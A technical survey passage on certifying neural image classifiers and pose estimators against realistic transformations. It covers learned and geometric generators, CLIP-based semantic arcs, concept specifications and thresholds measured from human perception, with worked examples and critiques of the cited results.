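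Mirman and colleagues leave the user to decide which network, if either, to trust. If the user trusts the generator, the calculation tests the classifier. If the user trusts the classifier, the calculation tests the generator, and Mirman and colleagues use it this way to compare how well four generators turn a head. If the user trusts neither, the result shows how consistent the two networks are with each other. This accurately describes what the proof establishes, but it does not resolve the objection, because two networks can agree on a picture that people would describe differently.

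### Sets learned from pairs of pictures

GCert and ApproxLine have no measure of how well their images cover a real change. Wong and Kolter proposed one in 2020, for generators trained on pairs of pictures in which the second is an altered version of the first. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives their perturbation set as

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }.

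The generator receives the picture x and a latent point. Two more networks compute μ(x), the average latent position of the changes to x, and σ(x), their spread. The perturbation set contains the images generated from latent points in a ball around μ(x), so the images can vary in many directions at once. Because σ(x) rescales the ball, the same radius δ may allow a faint change in one picture and a strong one in another. Certified radii are therefore hard to compare between pictures or between generators.

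Wong and Kolter proved that if the training error is low enough, then with high probability a real altered picture x̃ has a latent point z of length at most α whose generated image lies within a distance β of x̃. This only partly addresses the missing images, because the real picture may lie outside the set of generated images. To cover it, a verifier would have to allow additional pixel changes of size β around every generated image. The result also applies only to the kind of change in the training pairs, so it does not extend to a type of snow that none of them show. Even if the latent ball generates images close to every real change, it may also generate images whose class has changed.

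In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori, Robey and colleagues (2022) used these sets in formal proofs. They joined the generator to the classifier and checked whether the correct class scores highest for every z in the ball. Their examples include changes of scale, brightness, contrast and blur on MNIST, and of brightness and fog on CIFAR-10. The thesis restates this work.

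Unlike GCert, they keep the S-shaped function at the end of the generator. A common choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number t into a brightness between 0 and 1. Most verifiers are built for ReLU, and straight-line bounds on a sigmoid can be very loose. Suppose t can range from −6 to 6. At t = 0 the true brightness is 0.5, but any straight line that stays above the curve over the whole range must allow at least 0.66. The verifier may then find a failure that depends on a brightness of 0.66 at t = 0, which the generator never produces.

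Wu and colleagues deal with this by refining the bounds in a loop:

1. Enclose every S-shaped function between simple bounds and try to prove the claim.
2. If the proof succeeds, stop, because the claim also holds for the exact network.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, check it against the exact functions. A real counterexample refutes the claim.
4. If the counterexample is an artefact of the bounds, tighten them around that point and try again.

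In the example, splitting the range at t = 0 removes the excess there, because a line over each half can pass through the true value of 0.5. Tightening every function everywhere would create too many cases for a verifier, so the loop adds detail only where a false counterexample requires it. According to Robey, this approach gave significantly more precise results than earlier methods, both on the learned changes and on standard norm-ball problems.

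The approach is also used to test other tools. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a benchmark that joins such a generator to an MNIST classifier, with shearing as the learned change. Shearing has an exact formula, so the benchmark measures how well tools handle the joined network, but not how well a generator captures changes that have no known formula.

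Robey concedes that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but argues that failed proofs are informative. The verifier returns a picture as a counterexample, and a person can see whether it shows a recognizable digit that the classifier got wrong or a malformed one that the generator should not have produced. A malformed digit shows where the generator needs more training data. Robey also calls for people to validate the learned changes as well as the counterexamples.

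A successful proof produces no counterexample for a person to check, and an omission in the generator makes success more likely because it removes difficult images from the set. Validating the learned changes is therefore the more important half of the proposal. This is much harder for a high-dimensional ball than for a segment, because a person can look through a whole segment but can only sample a ball.

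### A generator built from geometry

For some objects, engineers can write the generator by hand instead of training it. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) does this for flat objects of known shape, such as road signs and runway markings. Its geometric generative model represents the object as a set of polygons. Given a camera's position and orientation, the model computes where each corner appears in the image, then tests whether each pixel lies inside a polygon to produce a black-and-white image. All the numbers in the model come from the camera and the object, so there is no training data that could have gaps.

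The second network is a pose estimator instead of a classifier, so it estimates the camera's position from the image. The true position is known for every generated image, so the aim is to guarantee that the estimate is correct and not only stable, as in the simulated road scenes of Yang and Rinard.

The proof starts from a grid of camera poses. If ε is the largest error on the grid, η the grid spacing, and L_G and L_E limits on how fast the generated image and the estimate can change, the error at any pose is at most

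(δ + η)(L_G · L_E + 1) + ε.

Here δ is the largest difference between two poses that give the same image. Santa Cruz and colleagues excluded orientations that would look alike because of the object's symmetry and found no identical images on their grids, so they set δ to zero. For a road sign at distances of 0.35 to 1.5 metres, they used about 1.58 million poses, and the largest error on the grid was 375 millimetres. With a spacing of 50 millimetres and L_E = 0.165, the formula gives a bound of 434 millimetres. The corresponding bound for rotation is 21.8 degrees.

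The error bounds for a 30-centimetre-long model of runway markings, 2,033 millimetres and 31.5 degrees, are too loose to be useful. They apply to a camera between 1.2 and 4 metres away that may move up to 0.6 metres to each side and up or down. An estimator that always returned the middle of this range, regardless of the picture, would be wrong by at most about 1,640 millimetres and 20 degrees.

The proof also requires a finite L_G, and Santa Cruz and colleagues use a value of 1. But a pixel in a black-and-white image flips all at once as the edge of a stripe passes over it, however small the camera movement, so the image's rate of change has no finite limit. A sound proof would need to bound how many pixels can flip between neighbouring grid poses. The error test does not resolve this, because all 500,000 poses it used for each object came from the grid itself.

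The part of the result that deals with image noise avoids this problem because it depends only on the estimator. If up to n pixels are wrong, whether scattered or clustered, the bound grows by L_E · √n, so 100 wrong pixels add less than 2 millimetres for the road sign. Santa Cruz and colleagues state that a large object in front of the sign, or a change in lighting across the whole picture, can exceed any such limit on wrong pixels. Their generator leaves out these changes by design, and other researchers turned to learned generators partly to cover them.

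## Transformations described in words

A generator needs example pictures of every change it covers. With a model trained on pictures and their captions, a user can name the change instead. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026; not the group behind FGV) use captions such as "a photo of triangular gyoza" to define a perturbation set. Their certificates are deterministic and exact, and require no training data for the change. But the certificates hold for points in the model's internal space, and those points may not correspond to any picture.

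### Pictures and captions as vectors

Yang and colleagues worked with CLIP, an openly available vision-language model from OpenAI. It has one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector of 512 numbers scaled to length 1, so every embedding is a point on a sphere. During training on captioned pictures, the networks learned to produce embeddings that point in similar directions for a picture and its caption.

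The similarity of two embeddings z and u is the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors of length 1, this equals the sum of the products of their entries, written ⟨z, u⟩. To build a classifier, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a samosa". If u_c is the embedding of the caption for class c, the prediction for a picture with embedding z is

f(z) = the class c for which ⟨z, u_c⟩ is largest.

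The boundary between two classes consists of the points equally similar to both captions. It is a flat cut through the sphere, no matter how complicated the image network is.

### Turning an embedding towards a word

To specify a change, the user writes two captions that differ only in the property, for example "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". (Gyoza are Japanese dumplings.) The embeddings of the two captions span a plane. The method splits the picture's embedding into a part that lies in this plane, of length r, and a perpendicular remainder z⊥. It then turns the first part towards the second caption and leaves the remainder alone. With e₁ and e₂ as perpendicular unit vectors in the plane, the embedding at angle φ is

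γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥.

The perturbation set is the arc that γ(φ) traces. It starts at the picture's own embedding and ends at the angle of either the second caption or a reference picture that shows the change. Yang and colleagues rescale this range to run from 0 to 1 and call the result the semantic extent.

For two classes c and c′, the margin is the difference between the two similarities. Along the arc it is

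m(φ) = ⟨γ(φ), u_c − u_c′⟩ = A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A = r⟨e₁, u_c − u_c′⟩, B = r⟨e₂, u_c − u_c′⟩ and C = ⟨z⊥, u_c − u_c′⟩ do not depend on φ. The first two terms add up to a single cosine wave of height R = √(A² + B²) with its peak at some angle ψ. The margin is therefore zero exactly where

cos(φ − ψ) = −C/R.

This equation has at most two solutions in a full turn, and none if C is larger than R in absolute value. The method solves it for every pair of classes and sorts the solutions. No pair of classes changes order between two neighbouring solutions, so the prediction is constant there, and the method can find it by classifying one point. With 1,000 classes there are 499,500 pairs and at most 999,000 angles, which a computer can sort quickly. The image network runs only once, on the unaltered picture, so its size has little effect on the running time.

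### An example in two dimensions

In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and z⊥ and C are zero. The vectors in this table are invented.

| Embedding of | Vector | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a samosa" | (1, 0) | 0° |
| "a photo of a round samosa" | (0.6, 0.8) | 53.1° |
| "a photo of a gyoza" | (0.28, 0.96) | 73.7° |
| the picture | (0.96, 0.28) | 16.3° |

The picture's similarity is 0.96 to the samosa caption and 0.54 to the gyoza caption, so the prediction is "samosa". The margin between the two classes is

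m(φ) = 0.72 cos φ − 0.96 sin φ,

which is zero when tan φ = 0.75, at 36.9 degrees. The arc runs from 16.3 to 53.1 degrees, so the prediction is "samosa" for extents from 0 to 0.56 and "gyoza" from there to 1.

In 512 dimensions, the rest of the picture also affects the prediction, through C. If A and B stayed the same and C were 0.1 in favour of "samosa", the prediction would change at 0.69. If C were above 1.2, no amount of turning would change the prediction.

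Yang and colleagues found the same kind of flip in CLIP. Turning the embedding of a samosa photograph towards "round" changed the prediction to "gyoza". Turning the embedding of a gyoza photograph towards "triangular" changed the prediction to "samosa" at an extent of 0.77. The caption "a soft photo of gyoza" changed the prediction to "dumplings" at 0.63, which is arguably correct because gyoza are dumplings. The phrase "on a plate" did not change the prediction.

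It is hard to say whether the flip to "samosa" is a mistake. A triangular gyoza is still a gyoza, so CLIP is wrong if only the shape has changed, but it may be right if the turned embedding also represents samosa-like pastry. With a generator, a person could look at the picture at 0.77 and decide, but here there is none. Yang and colleagues instead show the photographs whose embeddings are closest to the end of the arc. One is a samosa with a similarity of 0.92, which is still a distance of 0.4 from that point.

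### Allowing for misalignment

The embedding of a real altered picture may lie off the arc, so Yang and colleagues also certify every embedding within a distance δ of it. A move of length δ changes the margin by at most δ times the distance between the two class captions. If the margin over every rival class is larger than that, the prediction holds throughout the neighbourhood. In the example, the class captions are 1.2 apart, and δ = 0.1 shortens the certified "samosa" interval from 0.56 to 0.40. At δ = 0.36, nothing can be certified, not even the unaltered picture.

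They tested this on part of ImageNet, with changes of colour, style, texture and background. For several values of δ, they drew random embeddings within δ of the arc and compared the predictions with those on the arc. As δ grew, the certified share of the arc fell, while the predictions for the random embeddings mostly stayed the same. On the certified parts, the two sets of predictions still agreed close to 100% of the time.

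The theorem guarantees that last result if the code is correct. The high agreement elsewhere is also weak evidence, because in 512 dimensions a random step that favours no direction typically changes a given margin by only about a twenty-third of the worst case. The samples were embeddings, not pictures, so they cannot show how large δ needs to be. Yang and colleagues leave the choice of δ to the user, since estimating it would take additional annotation.

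Their formal assumption defines δ as the largest distance between the embedding of a picture and that of a matching caption. In CLIP this distance is large. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) describes the modality gap, in which picture and caption embeddings occupy separate regions of the sphere. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the similarity between pictures and the names of parts visible in them and found averages of only 0.16 to 0.19. Two embeddings with similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart, so these averages correspond to a distance of about 1.3.

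But no certificate is possible once δ reaches 1, because the margin cannot exceed the distance between the two class captions. A full caption fits a picture better than the name of a part does, but its similarity to the picture would have to exceed 0.5 for the distance between them to fall below 1. Taken literally, the assumption probably leaves nothing to certify in CLIP. Yang and colleagues concede only that the bound can become conservative when the gap is large, and hope that methods for reducing the gap will help. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) cites several findings that a smaller gap does not always improve results.

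A small δ makes more sense as the distance between the arc and the embedding of a picture that someone has really altered.

### Comparison with series of pictures

To see how well the arcs follow real changes, Yang and colleagues collected series of pictures in which one property changes gradually. AI image generators made some of the series, for three classes in each of three datasets. The others are photographs from eight datasets. For each series, they fitted an arc through the embeddings, measured the share of the arc on which the first prediction held, and compared it with the share on the arc defined by captions. If the prediction holds for 70% of the fitted arc and 60% of the caption arc, the discrepancy is 10 percentage points.

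The comparison used ExactLine to follow a pixel-by-pixel blend of the first and last pictures. The table gives some of the average discrepancies, in percentage points.

| Series | Pixel blend | Arc towards a caption | Arc towards the last picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, texture (generated) | 18.1 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Flowers, shape (generated) | 19.3 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Food, colour (generated) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
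| Cars, colour (photographs) | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Cars, background (photographs) | 21.4 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Mixed objects, style (photographs) | 10.5 | 11.9 | 7.8 |
| Aircraft, viewpoint (photographs) | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |

Arcs towards a caption usually did better than the blend, but not for the colour of food, the style of mixed objects or the background of aircraft. The blend is a weak baseline because its midpoint is a double exposure. For aircraft seen from different angles, even the better arc was off by more than a quarter of the range.

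Some of the best scores are also weak evidence. In 8 of the 24 comparisons with photographs, the arc towards the last picture had a discrepancy of zero. Yang and colleagues point out that this can happen when the prediction never changes along the series, in which case the comparison hardly tests where the boundary lies.

The photographs were not an independent check either, because CLIP helped choose and order them. Yang and colleagues grouped the photographs by CLIP embedding and ranked the groups by similarity to captions. A person then picked the final series. If CLIP represents "round" wrongly, the series may contain the same error. The generated series avoid this problem, but they cover few classes, and Yang and colleagues warn that they can contain artefacts.

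### Rules about wheels and ears

Words can also state what a classifier should recognise in a picture. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) introduced a specification language for this, Con_spec. A basic statement in Con_spec, such as "wheels > ears", means that a picture's embedding is more similar to the concept "wheels" than to "ears". A typical rule is that wheels > ears must hold whenever the classifier predicts "truck". The vector for each concept is the average embedding of dozens of captions, such as "a photo containing a metallic object". Mangal was also the first author of the 2023 argument that general semantic similarity cannot be formally specified.

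They applied these rules to a ResNet18, an image classifier that had learned from class labels and not from captions. Its second-to-last layer gives 512 numbers, w, which have no built-in connection to words. Mangal and colleagues therefore fitted a map,

z = Mw + d,

that brings w as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of the same picture. On test pictures, the map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings.

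A rule then becomes a short list of linear inequalities, because the classifier's last layer only computes weighted sums and the length of z cancels when two cosines are compared. A solver can search for a w that gives "truck" but breaks the rule in at most a few seconds. As with Yang and colleagues' arcs, the proof does not involve the layers that process the pixels.

The test data came from RIVAL-10, a collection of about 26,000 pictures in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes such as wheels, wings and ears. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training pictures had it. Pairing relevant with irrelevant attributes gave 522 comparisons, including 72 for trucks. Most held for a large majority of the test pictures, but those involving the attribute "text" did badly for trucks.

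The proofs were much less successful. Mangal and colleagues kept only the comparisons that held for over 95% of training pictures, and tried to prove them over boxes that give each of the 512 numbers a range. When CLIP itself was the classifier, the solver found a counterexample in every case, even for boxes that extended only a quarter of a standard deviation either side of the class average. For ResNet18, they also tried smaller boxes around groups of pictures that the network processes similarly. Two of the 11 boxes for trucks and one of the 10 for cars satisfied every rule, but each of these three contained a single point, so each proof only tested one input.

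A counterexample may not matter in practice, because a box contains many combinations of numbers that no picture produces. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the failures to such combinations. But a successful proof covers every picture whose representation falls inside the box. This connects the proof to real pictures more firmly than an arc would, because an arc has no width and real pictures may all miss it.

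The group has since used the same comparisons without proofs. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) compares the pattern of true and false statements for a new picture with the patterns typical of right and wrong answers. This detected about 80% of cases correctly, both for ordinary mistakes and for attacks. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes similar checks for an experimental NASA rover, where a statement such as "the rover has reached a traffic cone" counts as true if the similarity between caption and camera picture exceeds 0.4.

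### Whether the direction matches the word

Both methods prove facts about vectors. An arc represents a change in pictures only if its direction matches what people mean by the word and the embedding of a real picture moves along the arc when the property changes.

Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that directions in embedding space have meaning. For 20 pairs of classes in each of four datasets, they drew a line from the average picture embedding of one class to that of the other. The further along this line a new picture lay, the more likely it was to belong to the second class. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) likewise finds that pictures can be ordered by a continuous attribute using their embeddings. However, Yang and colleagues' test used a direction derived from pictures, while their certificates use one derived from captions.

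They also found that replacing a word in the caption with a synonym, or rephrasing the rest of the caption, changed the embedding only slightly. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) points out that a slight change can still matter near a boundary, and *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* shows an ImageNet picture that CLIP misclassifies when the wording around the class name changes. None of these checks involved asking people whether a direction matches a word.

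Kazmierczak and colleagues give a reason to doubt that CLIP's direction for a part of an object, such as "beak", tracks whether that part is visible. They compared pictures of the same class with and without a given part. For birds, CLIP's average similarity between the picture and the part's name was 0.156 in both cases. Across three datasets, the pictures without the part scored higher in 40% to 50% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Pictures from a class that never has the part scored clearly lower. CLIP's direction for "beak" may therefore reflect whether the picture shows the kind of animal that has a beak more than whether a beak is visible.

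This makes the rules about trucks less convincing as explanations. If "wheels > ears" holds for a truck whose wheels are hidden, the rule cannot show that the classifier recognised wheels. Captions that combine objects may also match the wrong pictures. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that comparing a picture with a caption loses the information about which property belongs to which object, so "a red car" may match a white car in front of a red house.

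There is also evidence that the same change moves different pictures' CLIP embeddings in different directions. *StyleComposer* (2026) took five generated scenes, such as a lighthouse and a cat by a window, shifted the colours of each in 23 steps, and made versions of each in 12 textures. It then computed the average direction in which each scene's embedding moved for each type of change. The average similarity between scenes' directions was 0.24 for colour and 0.37 for texture, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The experiment used a different version of CLIP, and averaging over the whole colour wheel may hide a more consistent direction for a single colour, such as red.

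An embedding can also change a lot when the image barely changes. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reports that changes of less than 0.05 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved an embedding far along the main direction in which the embeddings vary.

Yang and colleagues compared positions on their arcs with positions on the arcs fitted to picture series, and found that they matched more closely than positions from pixel blends did. But both arcs start from the same picture, so their positions can be similar even if the arcs head in different directions. Two embeddings that have each moved 0.3 from the same start, at right angles to each other, still have a similarity of 0.91. *FlowSlider* (2026) judges image editing with a stricter measure, which subtracts the starting embeddings and then compares the direction in which the picture moved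 with the direction in which the caption moved. In the example, the two directions would have a similarity of zero.

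## Requirements measured from human performance

Most of the limits described so far came from someone's judgment, such as the 30 degrees of rotation chosen by eye, or from operating conditions. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, instead measured them by showing altered pictures to about 2,000 people and recording how strong each kind of change could get before people's answers got worse. They then required classifiers to keep performing well over the same range. Their check relies on sampling and proves nothing about any single picture, but a verifier could in principle use the measured ranges.

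### Scoring how much a viewer can still see

Because the same setting can be harmless in one picture and ruin another, Hu and colleagues limit a score for visual change, Δv, instead of the transformation's parameter. The score uses Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information a person could still extract from the altered copy. VIF is 1 for an unaltered picture, falls towards 0 as the picture degrades, and exceeds 1 if the change improves it. The score is

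Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′),

or 0 if the change improves the picture or a second formula rates it as invisible. In a follow-up study, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, give the example of a photograph with artificial frost. A trace of frost scores 0.005, and two heavier layers score 0.71 and 0.96.

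A limit on Δv excludes the night photograph that a fixed brightness shift turns black, since a black picture retains no information and has a Δv of 1. But Δv covers the whole picture, so a small stop sign can disappear while most of the information remains. Δv also doesn't work for rotation. Shen and colleagues restrict it to pixel-level changes and leave geometric ones to future research.

### Two requirements on averages

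Correctness-preservation concerns accuracy. Over all altered pictures with Δv up to a threshold t_c, the classifier must be right at least as often as on the originals:

P(f(x′) = O(x) | Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ P(f(x) = O(x)).

Prediction-preservation concerns consistency. Over changes up to a threshold t_p, the classifier must keep its answer at least as often as it does under barely altered pictures:

P(f(x′) = f(x) | Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ P(f(x′) = f(x) | Δv ≤ ε).

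Here ε is a small threshold, and only the faintest changes score below it. Engineers can check this requirement on unlabelled pictures.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two requirements with three photographs and six copies of varying brightness. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classified one of the three originals and two of the six copies. It met the first requirement because its accuracy was 33% on both sets. It failed the second because it kept its answer on all three copies with the faintest changes but on only five of the six copies overall.

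### From answers to a threshold

Hu and colleagues started with 50 transformations from two software collections. They kept those that could vary continuously and that matched a hazard on a computer vision checklist, such as an out-of-focus camera. They then selected one transformation per hazard, which left eight.

Participants had to decide whether a picture showed a car. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise that limited further processing in the brain. For each transformation, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures and collected five answers for every picture, for a total of 80,000 answers across all transformations. No participant saw two versions of the same picture, so the consistency data come from comparing different people's answers, not one person's answers before and after the change.

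To find t_c, the researchers sorted the pairs by Δv, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a binomial test to calculate the probability of so few correct answers in an interval if people were still as accurate as they were on the original images. The threshold t_c is the point where accuracy drops significantly.

The next table works through this step for Gaussian noise, using invented answers. It assumes 100 intervals of ten pictures each and 90% accuracy on the originals.

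| Δv | Correct answers, of 50 | Probability of so few without a real drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 to 0.89 | 44 | 38% |
| 0.89 to 0.90 | 42 | 12% |
| 0.90 to 0.91 | 40 | 2.5% |

The last row is below the usual 5% limit, so the threshold is 0.91, matching the published value. (The paper's written rule selects the first interval with a probability of at least 5%. For an ordinary test this would be backwards, so the table follows the paper's stated aim of finding the drop.) The rule returns the upper end of the interval, so the "tolerated" range includes a short stretch where people already do worse. Using fewer participants would also tend to raise the threshold, because a small sample can miss a real drop.

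Hu and colleagues published these thresholds for ImageNet pictures and, for four of the changes, for the much smaller pictures of CIFAR-10:

| Change | ImageNet, t_c | ImageNet, t_p | CIFAR-10, t_c | CIFAR-10, t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour channel shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | | |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | | |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
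| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | | |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86.) Most of these ranges are wide, and people could still spot a car even with most of the visual information gone. The values for contrast are hard to explain, since t_p is 0.28 for one collection and 0.86 for the other.

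Hu and colleagues tested whether the thresholds depend on which pictures are shown by repeating the analysis on two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures. The resulting curves agreed with those from the full data within their margins of error, though some agreement was inevitable because each subset is part of the full data. The researchers state that the thresholds do not carry over to a different kind of picture.

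### Checking a classifier

To check ResNet50 under Gaussian noise, Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 ImageNet pictures and added random noise with Δv up to 0.91. Average accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy copies, a gap of 0.0045. The gap's standard deviation was 0.0061. To pass with 95% confidence, a classifier needs

gap + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0.

For ResNet50, the left side is 0.0145, so the model fails correctness-preservation. It also fails prediction-preservation, where the gap is 0.0011 and the standard deviation is 0.0045, which makes the left side 0.0085.

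With this much spread, however, no classifier could have passed. The gap would have to be −0.0100 or lower, which would require ResNet50 to have an accuracy of 100.5% on the noisy pictures. The standard deviation measures how much batches of 50 differ from one another, so larger batches would reduce it, but more batches would not. If the test instead used the uncertainty of the average over all 200 batches, which is about 14 times smaller, ResNet50 would still fail, but some other models might pass.

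This affects the 2022 study's main result, that none of the 13 pre-trained classifiers met either requirement with 95% confidence. Hu and colleagues found this unsurprising because nobody had trained the models on the full range of changes. For the ImageNet models, the strictness of the test may be enough to explain the result. Their accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, and in 7 of 24 comparisons they kept their answers slightly more often over the whole range than under the faintest changes. The CIFAR-10 models had clearer problems, with accuracy falling by 0.8 to 8 points.

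All these accuracies are for deciding whether a picture shows a car, which makes them look high. If cars made up one in ten of the CIFAR-10 test samples, as they do in the full collection, a model that always answered "no car" would score 90%. The weakest model scored 91.3% under contrast changes.

Hu and colleagues also argue that their requirements reveal weaknesses that a standard benchmark with five fixed strengths per change misses. One of their examples is doubtful. For JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, the model RLAT ranks first on the benchmark and for prediction-preservation, but only fifth for correctness-preservation. Its accuracy reportedly fell by 4.8 points, while it kept 97.7% of its answers. Both requirements use the same threshold here, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions can fall only if answers change, so a 4.8-point fall means RLAT kept at most about 95.2% of its answers.

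The general criticism of fixed strengths is better supported. Shen and colleagues found that the benchmark's Gaussian noise covers only 44% of the range of Δv and almost none of the range below 0.5.

### Later uses of the human data

In the 2024 study, Shen and colleagues extended the experiment to 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of change and 16 categories of object. They replaced the pass-or-fail threshold with a curve of accuracy against Δv, and compared the areas under the model and human curves. None of the 21 models matched human accuracy over the whole range. Under Gaussian noise, the best three, including DINOv2, did better than people once Δv exceeded 0.85, and they kept their answers at least as consistently as people throughout. The largest gaps between models and people were for blur.

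The human performance curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were those for five kinds of blur. Shen and colleagues suggest reusing the human data within each group, which would reduce the work needed to cover new changes. Models still need a separate test for each kind, since most of them handled uniform noise better than Gaussian noise.

In *DecompoVision*, Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023) applied the requirements to systems that also have to locate objects. They split the task into finding an object and naming it, and proved that a system that meets the requirement for each part also meets the combined one. Two detectors with the same overall score had different strengths. On a scale from 0 to 1, one met the requirement for finding people to a degree of 0.77 and the requirement for naming them to a degree of 0.84. For the other, the figures were 0.81 and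 0.73.

An engineer can run all these checks without access to a model's internals and defend the range with data. But people were asked only whether they could recognise the object, not whether the picture was realistic. In *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for systems that estimate motion and depth, participants judged realism by choosing which of three strengths looked most like a reasonable corruption of the scene. Their choices agreed with the benchmark's settings 87% of the time on average.

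### Giving the range to a verifier

*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) noted that proving that a system meets such a requirement would take formal verification. Three years later, *DecompoVision* still listed verification as future work. Meanwhile, verifiers have used ranges from other sources. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, used brightness levels from 80% to 120% of the original.

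The measured threshold limits Δv, but a verifier takes limits on a parameter, such as the brightness shift. A program can do the conversion before the proof begins, so the verifier never has to process the VIF formula. For each picture, the program increases the strength of the change until Δv reaches the threshold, perhaps at a brightness shift of 0.35, and gives the verifier the range from 0 to 0.35. This range differs between pictures. The proof holds for the whole range, although the program has computed Δv only at some of the shifts in it.

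How well this works depends on the transformation. Brightness and contrast are the easiest, because the altered pictures form a straight segment apart from the cut-off at black and white. The same is true of haze, which *DeepCert* (2021) describes as

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where C is the colour of the haze and ε its strength. A verifier can follow such a segment exactly through a ReLU network, as GCert does. Changes with more parameters can also work. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included a benchmark that expresses a change called a bias field with 16 numbers, in a layer placed in front of the classifier. JPEG compression needs no verifier at all if the software offers only a hundred or so quality settings, because a program can test every one.

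Gaussian noise is the hardest case. It has a separate random value for each pixel, and participants saw only typical patterns. A norm ball large enough to contain those patterns also contains carefully arranged changes of the same size, including some that could turn one digit into another. The human data don't include such changes. A verifier could instead fix one noise pattern and vary its strength, but the proof would then cover only that pattern.

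The human ranges are also hard to certify because they are wide. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) divided rotations of up to 40 degrees either way into 200 slices for each MNIST digit. Its verifier proved the classification correct in 82.1% of the slices, but only 15% of the digits passed in every slice. Human thresholds near 0.9 would probably cause similar losses, and many of the failures could be real errors by the classifier.

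If a verifier proved that every test picture keeps its class throughout its range, prediction-preservation would follow for those pictures, because the classifier would keep 100% of its answers. The reverse does not hold, because a classifier can meet the requirement on average and still change its answer somewhere in every picture's range.

### Pictures that people lose early

An average threshold can also hide pictures that nobody recognises. In the invented table, people gave 42 correct answers out of 50 for Δv between 0.89 and 0.90, and the test found no significant drop. The same total is possible if all five viewers got one picture wrong and 42 of the 45 answers on the other nine were correct.

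Suppose that picture shows a distant car that people can no longer make out once Δv passes 0.4. A certificate up to 0.91 would guarantee the answer "car" even between 0.4 and 0.91. Switching to "no car" in that range would be reasonable, but the verifier would report it as a failure. A lower threshold for all pictures would avoid many of these cases, but it would also exclude changes that people handle easily in most pictures.

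A separate threshold for each picture would be better, but five viewers are too few to set one. If all five recognise the car, we can be 95% confident only that more than 55% of people would. To be equally confident that more than 95% would, we need 59 viewers who all recognise it. For changes such as blur or frost, showing viewers only the strongest version may be enough, assuming that anyone who recognises it would also recognise the weaker ones. For 1,000 test pictures and one transformation, that means 59,000 answers, fewer than the 80,000 that Hu and colleagues collected in total. Collecting that many is feasible for a test set, but collecting 59 answers for each new picture a car's camera takes is not.

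A formula could set a limit for each image without viewers, but its limits would need checking against human answers. In 2020, Hu and colleagues used a formula to find how much Gaussian noise would remain invisible in a single street photograph, and got a variance of up to 0.067. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that much noise typically changes each value by about a quarter of the full scale, which anyone would notice. The object detector YOLOv4 mistook a sign for a traffic light at a much lower variance of 0.001.

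## Distances fitted to labels and human similarity ratings

Another way to bring human judgment into a guarantee is to keep the ball and change how it measures distance. The perturbation set is then

S(x) = {x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε},

where d comes from labelled pictures or from people's ratings of similarity. A distance that matched human classes exactly would amount to a perfect classifier, so all the distances below are approximations.

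### Projected Displacement

A norm ball allows equally large changes in every direction. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes Projected Displacement (PD), a measure that counts only the part of a change that leads towards another class.

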